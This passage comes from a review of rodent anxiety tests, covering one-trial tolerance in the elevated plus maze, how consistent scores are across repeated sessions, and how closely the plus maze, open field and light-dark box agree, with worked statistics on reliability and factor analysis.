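Two later studies tested the phobia explanation more directly. In *One-trial tolerance to the effects of chlordiazepoxide in the elevated plus-maze* (2002), rats first explored a maze with four open arms, a maze with four closed arms or an ordinary one, and were then tested with chlordiazepoxide in the ordinary maze. The paper concludes that a learned phobia of the open arms does not cause the tolerance. *Free versus forced exposure to an elevated plus-maze* compares the usual procedure of placing the animal on the maze with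 letting it enter freely. The animals avoided the open arms from the start, so they had not learned to do so on the first visit.

The comparison of free and forced exposure also suggests that some early entries into the open arms are attempts to escape the maze, which the usual score would count as boldness. Free entry partly reduced the tolerance, as expected if failed escape attempts contribute to it. The study's interpretation broadly follows Rodgers and Shepherd's explanation and a related one by Bertoglio and Carobrez.

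Researchers have also tried changing the conditions of the second test. In *A novel elevated plus-maze procedure to avoid the one-trial tolerance problem*, Schneider, Ho and colleagues tested rats twice, 28 days apart. According to Tucker and McCabe's *Behavior of Male and Female C57BL/6J Mice Is More Consistent with Repeated Trials* (2017), undrugged rats behaved as they had the first time, but midazolam, another benzodiazepine, reduced avoidance only if the second test was in a different room. A new room could make the rats curious again, or make the maze harder to recognise. In DBA/2 mice, by contrast, Rodgers's group found in *Resistance of experientially-induced changes in murine plus-maze behavior to altered retest conditions* (1997) that the change in behaviour after the first test persisted even when the retest conditions were altered, and described it as a sign of heightened fear.

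The loss of a reason to explore fits most of these results, and the phobia explanation fits the fewest. But testing after long intervals or giving memory-impairing doses can't distinguish between the explanations, because all of them require the animal to remember something. Bessa and colleagues (2005) mention another possible explanation, that the animals walk less in a familiar maze, and consider the meaning of the change unclear. Walking less cannot explain Rodgers and Shepherd's results, since their experienced mice made at least as many arm entries as mice new to the maze.

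### Do the two visits measure the same thing?

Factor analysis can also test whether a mouse's open-arm score reflects the same tendency on both visits. If it does, the scores from both visits should load on one factor. Armario and Nadal report that in two analyses, different factors influenced open-arm entries on the first and second visits. A mouse's rank in the group on its first visit may therefore be a poor predictor of its rank on the second.

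The grouping of measures by visit fits the idea that anxiety, curiosity and attempts to escape contribute in different proportions once the animal knows the maze, but it does not prove that the second visit involves a different emotion. Open-arm time and open-arm entries from the same five-minute session are both affected by events such as a noise in the corridor or rough handling beforehand. Those events alone would tend to group the measures by visit, even if the animal's underlying tendency stayed the same.

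Studies that directly correlated behavior on the two visits have found good, moderate and poor agreement, so they don't resolve the question. Armario and Nadal suggest that the animals' memory and motives could explain these differences. Animals with poor memory for places should behave much the same way both times. Very curious animals should explore the open arms less once the novelty has gone, while very anxious ones might explore them more as they calm down. If a group contains both curious and anxious animals, its average could stay the same even though many individuals change rank.

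### Five visits to the plus maze or the zero maze

Tucker and McCabe compared the plus maze with the ring-shaped elevated zero maze. They tested each of 168 male and female C57BL/6J mice five times in one of the two mazes, at intervals of a day or a week.

On the first visit, the mice covered similar distances in the two mazes, but they spent about 40% of the session in the open parts of the ring-shaped maze and about 20% on the open arms of the plus maze. By the fifth visit, open time in the plus maze had fallen to about 7%, whether the visits were daily or weekly. Most of the fall came between the first and second visits, when open time dropped by about half and distance by about 35%.

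The ring gave much steadier scores. With daily tests, open time fell only from about 40% to 33%, and the difference from the first visit was significant only on the fifth. With weekly tests, open time didn't fall until after the third visit. The ring's shape may contribute to this steadiness, because a mouse has to cross an open section to get from one sheltered section to the other, so it will spend some time in the open as long as it keeps moving around.

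Scores in the zero maze aren't always this stable. Tucker and McCabe cite another laboratory in which open time fell significantly after one day in males of the same strain. Those mice had spent only about 15% of their first visit in the open sections, and their maze had transparent walls and much dimmer light. Tucker and McCabe also didn't test a drug, and a steady score in the zero maze does not guarantee that a benzodiazepine would work there a second time. In File's study, chlordiazepoxide stopped working in the plus maze even though the control rats' scores were steady.

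Open-arm exploration can even increase with repetition. In *Repeated elevated plus maze trials as a measure for tracking within-subjects behavioral performance*, Schrader, Taylor and colleagues (2018) tested eight male rats in a plus maze twice a week for 13 sessions of 15 minutes. Time on the open arms rose unevenly, by an average of about 12.5 seconds per session, while general activity stayed fairly stable. The researchers had restricted the rats' food to encourage exploration, and hunger may have kept them searching the open arms.

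### Repeating the light-dark box and the open field

Bicakci, Sarkar and colleagues (2022) tested 12 C57BL/6J mice six times in the light-dark box (*Anxiolytic-like Effects of the Positive GABAB Receptor Modulator GS39783*). They found no significant change in the share of time the mice spent in the light, the number of times they entered it, or the delay before their first entry.

Bicakci and colleagues also divided the mice into an anxious and a non-anxious half by their first scores, and the halves still differed in all the later tests. This is better evidence of a lasting tendency than a steady average, which can stay the same even when many individuals change rank. But there were only 12 mice. Females also generally spent less time in the light than males, so part of the lasting difference may be between the sexes.

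Light-dark scores also held steady in van der Staay and colleagues' rats, although the animals moved around less each day. In the open field, the same rats moved less over five days and spent more time in the corners, which would normally count as a sign of growing anxiety. But they may have stayed in the corners because they had finished exploring the empty arena.

Results from some versions of the light-dark test change when an animal is tested again. Rodgers and Shepherd cite one study in which mice spent less time in the light when they returned to the box. Schneider and colleagues cite another, by Holmes and colleagues, which found more anxiety-related behaviour when a test of how readily mice come out into the light was repeated. The light-dark box has given more consistent results on retesting than the plus maze, but a laboratory would still need to check its own version.

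### Midazolam after two practice visits

If untreated animals change mainly between their first and second visits, a researcher could give them two practice visits before starting the experiment. Améndola, Ratuski and Weary (2019) did this in *Variation in the onset of CO2-induced anxiety in female Sprague Dawley rats*, a study of whether carbon dioxide, which laboratories use to kill rats, makes them anxious. They used the plus maze to check that their dose of midazolam reduced anxiety.

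These rats spent an average of 23 seconds on the open arms with midazolam and 13 seconds without it, although by the usual account of one-trial tolerance the drug should have had no effect. They also entered the open arms more often with the drug (4.0 entries versus 2.3), but this difference was not significant.

The result is only a weak reason to doubt that the drug's effect always disappears. The study used only six rats, and the difference in time was barely significant. Améndola and colleagues also gave the control treatment before midazolam, so the drug's effect can't be distinguished from the effect of one more visit. Schrader and colleagues' rats spent more time on the open arms over repeated visits without any drug, and a similar increase could account for some of the extra ten seconds. Reversing the order for half of the rats would have helped to separate the two effects.

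### Before-and-after experiments

Researchers often want to compare the same animals before and after an injury, a diet or a course of treatment. Tucker and McCabe's results show that this comparison can be badly misleading in the plus maze. Suppose a group of mice spends 20% of its first session on the open arms and 10% of its second, a week after a mild head injury. Uninjured mice would be expected to show about the same fall, so the injury may have had no effect, even though it seems to have made the mice anxious.

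The remedy is to retest an untreated group on the same schedule and compare the changes in the two groups. Schrader and colleagues consider repeated plus-maze tests valid only with such a group. The untreated group also guards against mistaking regression to the mean for a treatment effect. When a mouse gets an extreme score on one test, the score is usually due partly to chance, so the mouse's next score will tend to be closer to the average even if nothing has happened to it.

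Bicakci and colleagues' main experiments show how easily this can be mistaken for a drug effect. They gave 45 mice an inactive injection and two doses of an experimental drug, GS39783, on separate occasions in varying order. The drug had no overall effect on time in the light, but it seemed to reduce anxiety in the mice that were most anxious after the inactive injection. Across all the mice, anxiety after the inactive injection accounted for 20% of the variation in the drug's apparent effect.

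That relationship could arise without any drug effect. If two sets of scores have equal spread and a correlation of *r*, the first score will account for a share of

(1 − *r*)/2

of the variation in the change between them. With a correlation of 0.6 between tests, this is exactly 20%. Regression should also have made the boldest mice look more anxious on the drug, and they showed no significant change, so the drug may have had some real effect. But in a further experiment, in which the mice had a separate test at the start, their scores on that test were unrelated to the drug's effect. The mice had received electric shocks in between, which might have disturbed a real relationship. Testing some mice twice with only the inactive injection would have shown how much of the pattern was due to chance.

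An untreated group can correct for a change in the average score between tests, but not for a change in what the score responds to. If both groups have already been in the plus maze, mice given a benzodiazepine may explore as little as untreated mice, and an effective drug will appear to have no effect. Testing separate animals at each time point is safer because every mouse is new to the maze, but it takes more animals and the researcher can no longer follow changes in individual mice.

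## How closely the three tests agree

If the plus maze, the open field and the light-dark box all measure anxiety, a mouse that avoids the open arms of the maze should also avoid the centre of the field and the bright side of the box. Psychologists call this kind of agreement between tests of the same thing convergent validity. They also look for discriminant validity, which means that a test's results do not correlate with things it is not meant to measure. For these tests, the most important of those things is general activity, because two tests that both measure activity will agree even if neither measures anxiety.

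### Campbell and Fiske's table

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check both kinds of validity at once. A researcher measures several traits in the same subjects, each by several methods, and puts all the correlations in one table. For example, the traits might be sociability and punctuality, and the methods a questionnaire and ratings by friends. The correlation between two methods of measuring the same trait should be clearly above zero and higher than the correlations between different traits, even those measured by the same method.

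That last requirement is hard to meet, because scores from the same method often correlate for reasons unrelated to the traits. Someone who agrees with every statement on a questionnaire will score high on both sociability and punctuality. A mouse that hears a door slam during its five minutes in the maze may get unusual scores on every measure recorded there.

Data from a large rat experiment can fill in a small version of the table. Researchers crossed Roman high- and low-avoidance rats, two lines bred to learn quickly or slowly to avoid an electric shock. They put 908 second-generation descendants through the open field, the plus maze and several other tests, 10 to 20 days apart. Here, closed-arm entries and distance travelled at the edge of the arena stand for activity, and open-arm time and distance travelled in the centre stand for willingness to enter exposed places.

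| Comparison | Scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different tests | distance in the centre and open-arm time | 0.16 |
| Same trait, different tests | distance at the edge and closed-arm entries | −0.02 |
| Different traits, same test | distance in the centre and distance at the edge | −0.42 |
| Different traits, same test | open-arm time and closed-arm entries | 0.30 |
| Different traits, different tests | distance in the centre and closed-arm entries | 0.27 |
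| Different traits, different tests | distance at the edge and open-arm time | 0.02 |

By Campbell and Fiske's standard this is a poor result. Distance in the centre agreed better with closed-arm entries, a measure of activity, than with open-arm time. The choice of open-field score is probably part of the reason. A restless rat covers more ground in the centre even if it is no bolder, so time in the centre might have agreed better with open-arm time. But the two activity scores did not agree at all.

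Open-arm time does better on one check of discriminant validity, as its correlation with how much the rats moved during half an hour in a plain cage was 0.00. Armario and Nadal also found, in their own rats, that open-arm time was independent of activity in an unfamiliar circular corridor.

### Three kinds of agreement

When researchers report that two anxiety tests agree, they may be comparing any of these:

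- **Individual animals.** The mice that avoid the open arms most are also the ones that avoid the light most.
- **Strain averages.** Strains that avoid the open arms more on average also avoid the light more on average.
- **Effects of treatments.** A drug or stressor that reduces avoidance in one test also reduces it in the other.

The tests can agree in one way without agreeing in others. Suppose diazepam adds exactly 20 seconds to every mouse's time on the open arms and 20 seconds to its time in the light. The tests then agree perfectly about the drug, but no mouse's rank has changed in either test, so if the ranks were unrelated before, they still are.

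Two tests can agree on strain averages but not on individuals, because differences between strains and differences within them have different causes. Animals within an inbred strain differ mainly because of upbringing, fights with cage mates and chance, while differences between strains raised in the same laboratory are mostly genetic. Genes that affect behaviour in both tests will make the strain averages agree, even if the causes of differences within a strain affect only one test. Tests can also agree on individuals but not on strain averages. For example, mice that had a rough journey to the laboratory might avoid exposed places in both tests, while the strain averages disagree because one strain sees badly.

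Researchers who want to sort rats into anxious and calm groups need the tests to agree on individual animals, but for drug screening it can be enough that the tests agree on the effects of treatments.

### Individual animals

Belzung and Le Pape (1994), in *Comparison of Different Behavioral-Test Situations Used in Psychopharmacology for Measurement of Anxiety*, gave hybrid mice five tests: response to a new object in a familiar place, response to new places, a light-dark box, a holeboard and a plus maze. They then ran a principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, on two scores from each test.

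The first of two components was avoidance of novelty, and only the new object and the new places were strongly related to it. The second combined movement and exploration, and included both the holeboard and the plus maze. The light-dark box was moderately related to both components. So a mouse that avoided a new object was not especially likely to avoid the open arms of the plus maze.

Ramos and Mormède have a good objection to this analysis. The usual anxiety score, the share of entries made into open arms, had a loading of only 0.30 on the movement component, so that component accounts for 9% of the variation in the score. Ramos and Mormède suspect that a third component, which Belzung and Le Pape did not keep, would have fitted the score much better. Belzung and Le Pape's study therefore gives good evidence that open-arm avoidance differs from avoidance of novelty, but little evidence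 about whether it correlates with avoidance of light.

Clément, Joubert and colleagues (2007), in *Anxiety in Mice*, could have answered that question directly. They tested 94 mice of two strains, ABP/Le and C57BL/6ByJ, in a plus maze and on a small enclosed staircase. Two weeks later, they tested 81 of the same mice in a light-dark box and in a free-exploration test, in which a mouse lives in one half of a box for a day and can then choose whether to enter the other half.

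In the second pair of tests, the number of transitions in the light-dark box and the time spent in the light loaded on a component of their own (0.84 and 0.81), while all the free-exploration scores loaded on other components. Clément and colleagues concluded that the light-dark box reveals a different type of anxiety from the plus maze or the staircase. But they analysed the two pairs of tests separately, so no plus-maze score was in the same analysis as a light-dark score. Their results are evidence that the light-dark box differs from free exploration, but not that it differs from the plus maze.

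The same study also suggests that the choice of plus-maze score matters when comparing the maze with another test. Open-arm and closed-arm entries loaded together, at 0.86 and 0.83, on what looks like an activity component. Time on the open arms loaded on another component, in the same direction as head dips and the opposite direction to stretching and time on the central square. A researcher who correlates time in the light with open-arm entries may therefore be comparing it mainly with movement, at least in these mice.

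Other analyses have also produced a separate factor for each test. Ramos and Mormède describe one by File, who tested rats in the plus maze, in the Vogel test, which shocks rats as they drink, and in a test of how long two unfamiliar rats spend interacting. The analysis gave five factors, at least three of which looked like anxiety factors, each belonging to one test. File concluded that the tests measured three types of anxiety.

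### One component per test

The method can produce a separate component for each test even when the tests have something in common. For example, a researcher might take two scores from each of two tests, with a correlation of 0.7 between scores from the same test and 0.3 between scores from different tests.

The analysis starts by finding a component on which all four scores load equally, at about 0.76. It then finds a second that contrasts the two tests, with loadings of about 0.52 for one and −0.52 for the other. Each component has an eigenvalue, which is the amount of variation it accounts for, counted so that a single score is worth 1. Here the eigenvalues are

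1 + 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.3 and 1 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.1.

Clément and colleagues followed the common rule of keeping every component with an eigenvalue above 1, and both of these meet it. The usual next step is a varimax rotation, which makes the components easier to interpret while keeping them uncorrelated. After rotation, each score loads at about 0.91 on the component for its own test and at only 0.17 on the component for the other. The tests now look almost unrelated, although every score in one has a correlation of 0.3 with every score in the other.

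If the correlation between tests had been 0.36 instead of 0.3, the second eigenvalue would have fallen just below 1. The researcher would have kept only one component and might have called it general anxiety. A small change in the data can therefore decide whether a paper reports one kind of anxiety or two. Unfortunately, many of these studies emphasise the factors, although the plain correlations between tests are more informative.

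### Correlations that may come from movement

Lalonde and Strazielle (2008), in *Relations between open-field, elevated plus-maze, and emergence tests*, correlated the scores directly in C57BL/6J and BALB/c mice. Mice that walked and reared more in the open field made more visits to the open arms of the plus maze. These measures were also related to how quickly a mouse came out of a small toy object in a large enclosure.

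This agreement probably reflects general activity rather than anxiety, since the mice that walked more in the open field also made more visits to the closed arms. C57BL/6J was the more active strain in both tests, so pooling the strains could have created some of the correlation even if neither strain showed it alone.

One link between the tests depends on when the researcher measures movement. Ramos and Mormède cite a study in which activity during only the first two minutes in an open field correlated moderately with approach to the open arms. They discuss the idea, which they regard as still unproven, that fear controls how much a rat moves at the start of a session and exploration controls it later. If the idea is right, a total for the whole session mixes fear with exploration, and two tests could agree better over their first minutes than over their full length.

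### How unreliable scores hide a correlation

Two tests cannot agree better than their own reliability allows. If a mouse's rank on the plus maze changes a great deal from one day to the next for no lasting reason, its rank there can't match its rank in the light-dark box very closely, even if both tests respond to exactly the same tendency. Statisticians call this weakening attenuation, and the standard formula for it is

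observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

The true correlation is the one a researcher would find if both scores were free of chance variation. Reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5 would be low for a questionnaire but are plausible for a single five-minute session. With those reliabilities, the observed correlation would be the true correlation multiplied by the square root of 0.4 × 0.5, or about 0.45. A perfect true correlation would then appear as 0.45, and a true correlation of 0.6 as 0.27.

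Small studies will often miss correlations of that size. With 20 animals, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. Even if the two tests measured exactly the same thing, a study of 20 animals with these reliabilities would yield a significant correlation only about half the time. If the true correlation were 0.6, it would yield one about a fifth of the time. A study needs about 105 animals to have an 80% chance of detecting an observed correlation of 0.27. A report of "no correlation" between the plus maze and the open field in 20 mice is therefore very weak evidence that the two tests are unrelated.

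In a large study of 908 rats, the correlation between open-arm time and distance in the centre was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.22, so it is neither zero nor large. Dividing by 0.45 to correct for reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5 gives an estimated true correlation of about 0.36, which would mean that the two scores share about 13% of their lasting variation. Low reliability can make a moderate relationship look weak, but the reliabilities would have to be far below 0.4 and 0.5 to hide a strong one here.

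The formula assumes that chance affects the two tests independently. If an animal takes both tests on the same afternoon after a fight in its cage, the fight may lower both scores and inflate the correlation between the tests. The rats in the cross had at least ten days between tests, so such events are unlikely to have raised their correlation much.

### Strain averages

The strongest published agreement between all three tests comes from strain averages. In a 1997 study, Ramos and Mormède's laboratory tested males and females of six inbred rat strains in an open field, a plus maze, a light-dark box and a social interaction test. The researchers averaged the scores for each sex of each strain and ran a factor analysis on those 12 averages. Three factors accounted for 85.1% of the variation.

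The anxiety scores from the plus maze and the light-dark box loaded on the first factor, together with movement in the inner part of the open field. Strains that approached the centre of the arena also approached the open arms and the white compartment. Movement at the edge of the open field and closed-arm entries loaded on the second factor. This pattern nearly meets Campbell and Fiske's criteria, because measures of avoidance agreed across tests, as did measures of activity, and the two kinds of measure loaded on separate factors.

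The third factor fits less well. It combined defecation, which Hall had used as a sign of fear, with the time rats spent interacting. Groups that interacted less, and so should have been more anxious, also defecated less.

The analysis also had only twelve group averages for at least 13 scores. With so few groups, three factors would account for more than half of the variation even if the scores were random. The male and female averages of a strain are not independent, since males and females of the same strain share nearly all their genes. If the sample is really six strains, a single correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be significant. The pattern is encouraging, but it needs to be replicated with many more strains.

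Some of the agreement may also come from traits other than anxiety. Brown Norway rats, the only one of the six strains with pigmented eyes, avoided the white compartment least. Ramos and Mormède note that albino animals seem more sensitive to strong light, so eye colour may explain part of this strain's apparent boldness in the box.

The tests agree less well in mice. Across the nine strains that Griebel and colleagues tested, apparent anxiety in the light-dark box was essentially unrelated to apparent anxiety in the plus maze. Ramos and Mormède also describe contrasts between open-field and plus-maze results in the seven strains that Trullas and Skolnick tested. BALB/cJ and A/J mice walked the least in the open field, but BALB/cJ mice spent 90% of their time on the open arms of the plus maze and A/J mice only 2%. C57BL/6J mice walked three times as far as CBA/J mice in a brightly lit open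 field, yet they spent 6% of their time on the open arms, compared with 69% for CBA/J mice.

Ramos and Mormède take these contrasts as strong evidence that emotional reactivity has several dimensions. They are right if, as Hall held, a fearful animal walks less. But if walking in the open field mostly reflects activity, its lack of a relationship with open-arm time favors the plus maze, because it suggests that open-arm time measures something other than activity. Trullas and Skolnick's own factor analysis fits this second reading, since walking in the two tests loaded on one factor and open-arm avoidance on another.

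Even the ranking of two well-known strains can change between laboratories. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2011) found that female C57BL/6J mice looked less anxious than female BALB/cJ mice in both the open field and the plus maze. The C57BL/6J mice were also more active, which could explain why the two tests agreed. But Trullas and Skolnick found BALB/cJ mice to be the much bolder strain in the plus maze, and Griebel and colleagues also found BALB/c mice less avoidant than C57BL/6 mice in that test.

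Agreement between the three tests may also not extend to tests that use other kinds of danger. Brüske, Vendruscolo and Ramos compared Lewis and Spontaneously Hypertensive rats, which differ in the usual anxiety tests, in a test that exposed them to the smell of a cat. The smell made the rats more fearful, as expected, but the strains did not clearly differ. The smell may have frightened both strains so much that it left little room for a difference.

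### Effects of treatments

The tests agree best about treatments, at least on average. When Mohammad and colleagues pooled studies across the three tests, most of the drugs, stressors and genetic changes had detectable effects. In *The open field as a paradigm to measure the effects of drugs*, Prut and Belzung (2003) reviewed open-field experiments with benzodiazepines and with drugs that act on the same serotonin receptor as buspirone. These drugs reduced signs of anxiety in about two thirds of cases. That rate is too high for the open field to be unrelated to the plus maze, where benzodiazepines usually work, but the tests will still disagree in many single experiments.

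In *Relations between open-field- elevated plus-maze- and emergence tests in C57BL and 6J*, Lalonde and Strazielle found that some doses of chlordiazepoxide increased visits to the open arms of the plus maze, the share of visits made there and the time spent there, but had no effect in the open field. A researcher who had used only the open field would have missed the drug's effect. The two tests may involve different kinds of anxiety, or the plus maze may just detect smaller changes in the same kind. Raising the dose would not easily settle the question, because benzodiazepines also sedate at higher doses.

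Sensitivity to drugs can differ even between versions of one test. In Ramos and Mormède's laboratory, diazepam increased rats' transitions and the length of their visits to the white compartment of a light-dark box when the rats started in the white side. When they started in the black side, neither diazepam nor chlordiazepoxide had a detectable effect. Both versions were less sensitive to the drugs than the plus maze. Since diazepam's effect can differ between two versions of the same box, different results from the box and the maze don't necessarily mean that they measure different emotions.

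A treatment's different effects in two tests are harder to explain when they do not come from differences in sensitivity. In the experiment by Nosek and colleagues, the hour in a tube that made Fischer rats bolder in the plus maze also reduced movement in the open field, in both Fischer and Wistar Kyoto rats. It did not change total arm entries in the maze. Nosek and colleagues suggest that the open field better detects passive responses to stress, such as freezing, while the plus maze better detects active ones.

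Repeating the tests had a more consistent effect. On the second day, rats of both strains spent less time on the open arms and crossed fewer lines in the inner part of the open field. The results of the two tests therefore agreed for one treatment and disagreed for another within the same experiment, which is a reason to describe their agreement separately for each treatment.

### Shared chromosome regions

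Genetic mapping can show whether the same stretches of DNA affect behaviour in several tests. Researchers cross two strains and then breed the offspring with one another, which shuffles the original chromosomes. If the grandchildren that inherited one strain's version of a region consistently score higher, the region probably contains a gene that affects the score. Geneticists call such a region a quantitative trait locus. They express the strength of the evidence as a LOD score. A LOD score of 3 means that the data are 1,000 times as likely if the region has an effect as if it has none, and each further point multiplies that ratio by ten.

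The largest of these studies, *QTL analysis of multiple behavioral measures of anxiety in mice* (2004), tested 1,671 mice in an open field, a light-dark box, a plus maze, an elevated square maze and a box with a mirrored chamber. It found regions on several chromosomes with consistent effects across tests. Chromosome 15 affected the proportion of activity in the more threatening areas (LOD 16) and how long mice took to enter new areas (LOD 36). Chromosome 1 had its strongest effects on movement in the safer areas (LOD 35), and also affected defecation and urination (LOD 16).

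The genetic analysis found dimensions that ran across the tests, but when the researchers ran an ordinary factor analysis on the same mice's scores, they got factors that belonged mostly to single tests. One would expect this if the factor analysis had mainly picked up whatever affects all the scores in one session.

In other crosses, some chromosome regions affected behaviour in more than one test and others did not. Nosek and colleagues cite work in mice in which a region on chromosome 1 affected both open-field activity and open-arm entries, while a region on chromosome 12 did not affect both. They also cite the cross of Roman rats, in which a region on chromosome 5 affected open-arm entries in the plus maze as well as activity and rearing in the open field, while other regions did not affect both tests. The chromosome 5 region also affected how the rats learned about shocks, but had no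 detectable effect on startle or defecation. *Anxiety and fear in a cross of C57BL/6J and DBA/2J mice* reports regions on chromosome 1 that influenced both time in the centre of an open field and learned fear.

Shared regions are quite compatible with the low correlations between individual animals. If a region accounts for 5% of the variation in each of two scores and acts in the same direction on both, it adds only

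√(0.05 × 0.05) = 0.05

to the correlation between them. Three such regions would be enough to produce a correlation of 0.15, close to the 0.16 in the Roman rats. Regions with opposite effects on the two scores would reduce it again.

A region that affects behaviour in both the plus maze and the open field may contain a separate gene for each. Neighbouring genes are usually inherited together in a cross of this kind, because the original chromosomes recombine only once, when the first-generation offspring form their eggs and sperm. In the Roman rats, a region on chromosome 10 seemed to affect several kinds of fear, but a statistical test favoured two or more neighbouring genes over a single one. The same test could not rule out a single gene on chromosome 5.

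A gene can also affect all three tests without affecting anxiety. In the study of 1,671 mice, regions on chromosomes 4 and 8 mainly influenced how much the animals moved, both in the tests and in the home cage. The region on chromosome 15 is a better candidate for influencing a tendency that all three tests measure, because it changed the proportion of activity in the threatening areas, which a general increase in movement would not necessarily do.

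## Repeated testing and averaged scores as a measure of trait anxiety

A mouse's score in a five-minute test depends partly on how anxious the mouse generally is and partly on factors that vary from day to day. If a researcher tests the mouse several times and averages the scores, an unusual result on one day has less effect. The average should therefore be closer to the mouse's trait anxiety than a single score is.

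Psychologists use the same reasoning when they put many questions into one questionnaire. Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley (1983), in *Behavioral development and construct validity*, called this the principle of aggregation and listed the assessment of emotionality in animals as one of its applications. Most researchers who use the plus maze still test each animal once.

### How much averaging helps

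The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over *k* sessions when a single session has reliability *r*:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If a single session has a reliability of 0.4, lasting differences between animals account for 40% of the variance in scores and chance accounts for the other 60%. Averaging three sessions doesn't change the variance from lasting differences, which are the same in every session, but it cuts the chance variance from 60 to 20 because chance influences partly cancel out. Lasting differences then account for 40 parts in 60, so the averaged score has a reliability of 0.67.

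Each further session adds less. Two sessions would give 0.57, six would give 0.80 and ten would give 0.87.

The formula assumes that every session measures the same tendency equally well, which is doubtful for the plus maze because animals behave differently once they know it. The formula also applies to any lasting tendency, not only anxiety. A sluggish mouse will consistently make few open-arm entries, and averaging its scores will make them more reliable without making them a better measure of anxiety.

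### Reliability in earlier retest studies

Estimates of the plus maze's reliability (*r*) vary widely. Andreatini and Bacellar (2000), in *Animal models*, tested undrugged mice twice, a week apart. The intraclass correlation, a common estimate of reliability, was 0.02 to 0.05, so a mouse's first score barely predicted its second. They concluded that the scores may reflect state anxiety more than trait anxiety. If one session has a reliability of 0.05, a researcher would have to average scores from 38 sessions to reach a reliability of 0.67.

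Scores were more reliable in *Inter-individual differences in laboratory rats as revealed by three behavioural tasks*, which tested 36 male rats three times each in the plus maze and the open field. Open-arm time had a reliability of 0.26. It also rose across the three sessions, which lowers this estimate even if the rats keep their ranks. With the general rise removed, the reliability was 0.36. But the third session may have measured something different, because open-arm time had loadings of −0.98 and −0.77 on one factor in the first two sessions and only −0.07 in the third. In the open field, distance travelled had a reliability of 0.34, but time in the centre was not among the measures with significant reliability.

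Some related tests are far more reliable. In *The free-exploratory paradigm as a model of trait anxiety in rats*, each rat could stay in a familiar compartment or enter a new one. Liu and colleagues report that virtual plus mazes for people also give steady scores. The last column below shows the value the Spearman–Brown formula gives for each result.

| Score | Subjects | Time between sessions | Reliability of one session | Predicted for an average of three |
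|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus-maze scores | mice | 1 week | 0.02–0.05 | 0.06–0.14 |
| Open-arm time | rats | 5 days, then 14 days | 0.26 (0.36 with the general rise removed) | 0.51 (0.63) |
| Time in the new compartment | rats | 1 week | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Time in the new compartment | rats | 4 weeks | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Open-arm time, virtual maze | people | 4 weeks | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The free-exploration study also calculated kappa, which measures how often two sessions put an animal in the same category, corrected for chance. Kappa fell from 0.72 after one week to 0.26 after four, although the intraclass correlation hardly changed. A researcher who sorts rats into anxious and calm groups could therefore misplace many of them even with a fairly reliable score.

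The human result shows that a maze with open arms can give reliable scores, at least in people who know the drop is virtual. *Reliability of repeated exposure to the human elevated plus-maze in virtual reality* also found no significant change in the group's average time on the open arms, which was 91 seconds in the first test and 81 in the second.

Leaving out the first session may raise reliability. In *Repeatability analysis improves the reliability of behavioral data*, Rudeck, Vogl and colleagues (2020) put 68 male mice of three strains in an open field once a day for a week. Differences between individual mice explained only about 3% of the variance in distance travelled over the first three days, but 50% to 62% over any three consecutive days from the second day on.

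Part of that jump probably comes from the calculation. The mice walked about half as far on the second day as on the first, and Rudeck and colleagues describe adjusting for strain but not for day, so this decline would count as unexplained variation. They also measured activity rather than avoidance, and they wanted the mice to be familiar with the arena. In an anxiety test, the unfamiliar surroundings are meant to help make the animal anxious, so a researcher who discards the first visit may get a more reliable measure of something other than anxiety.

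### Nine tests in three weeks

In *Repeated behavioral testing and the use of summary measures reveal trait anxiety* (2025), Varga, Pejtsik and colleagues averaged scores on a much larger scale. They suspected that the usual tests mainly detect passing states, citing *Trait and state anxiety in animal models* (Goes and colleagues, 2009), among others. They thought each score results from an animal's trait anxiety interacting with the situation, so sampling more situations should reveal the trait.

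They used six cohorts:

- 54 male Wistar rats, in two cohorts, some of which also provided brain tissue
- 27 female Wistar rats
- 40 male C57BL/6J mice
- 28 male Long-Evans rats, which later went through startle and fear-conditioning tests
- 30 male Wistar rats, reared either in groups or alone

In the full design, each animal took the plus maze, the open field and the light-dark box once a week for three weeks, in one of six orders. Most of the cohorts then had a fourth week under harsher light. The plus maze and the open field were lit with dim light instead of infrared, which rodents can barely see, and the light-dark box had a brighter lit side.

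Seconds and entry counts have different units, so the researchers first put each measure on a common scale:

scaled score = −(score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

If rats spend between 10 and 110 seconds on the open arms, the boldest rat scores −1, the most avoidant scores 0, and a rat that spends 60 seconds there scores −0.5. A higher score means more apparent anxiety. A drawback is that one exceptionally bold rat compresses the other scores towards 0, the anxious end of the scale.

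A rat's single score was the time it spent in the exposed area on its first visit to a test. Its summary score averaged time and entries over two or three visits to the same test. For mice, both scores used only entries. A composite score then averaged the scores from different tests.

The group averages changed by very different amounts over the three sessions. The table gives Cohen's *f*, an effect size that compares the spread of the three session averages with the remaining variation. By convention, 0.1 is small, 0.25 medium and 0.4 large.

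| Measure | Male rats | Female rats | Male mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus maze, time on the open arms | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.29 |
| Plus maze, open-arm entries | 0.70 | 0.63 | 1.38 |
| Open field, time in the centre | 0.26 | no figure | 0.47 |
| Open field, centre entries | 0.20 (not significant) | no figure | 0.78 |
| Light-dark box, time in the light | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.19 (not significant) |
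| Light-dark box, entries into the light | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.16 (not significant) |

In the light-dark box, time in the light was stable across repeated trials, but entries changed significantly in both male and female rats. In females, entries changed as much as open-arm time did in males. Varga and colleagues nonetheless describe behaviour in the box as stable. The change in entries matters because they make up half of the summary score for rats.

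Individual animals' ranks were also most stable in the light-dark box, which had the highest reliability for most measures, while the plus maze had the lowest. This fits the smaller experiment by Bicakci and colleagues, in which mice that avoided the light on their first visit kept avoiding it on five more visits.

### Stronger correlations between the tests

Single scores from the three tests did not correlate consistently with one another, but summary scores did in both rats and mice. These correlations grew stronger as Varga and colleagues combined more sessions and measures. They interpret the shared variation as trait anxiety.

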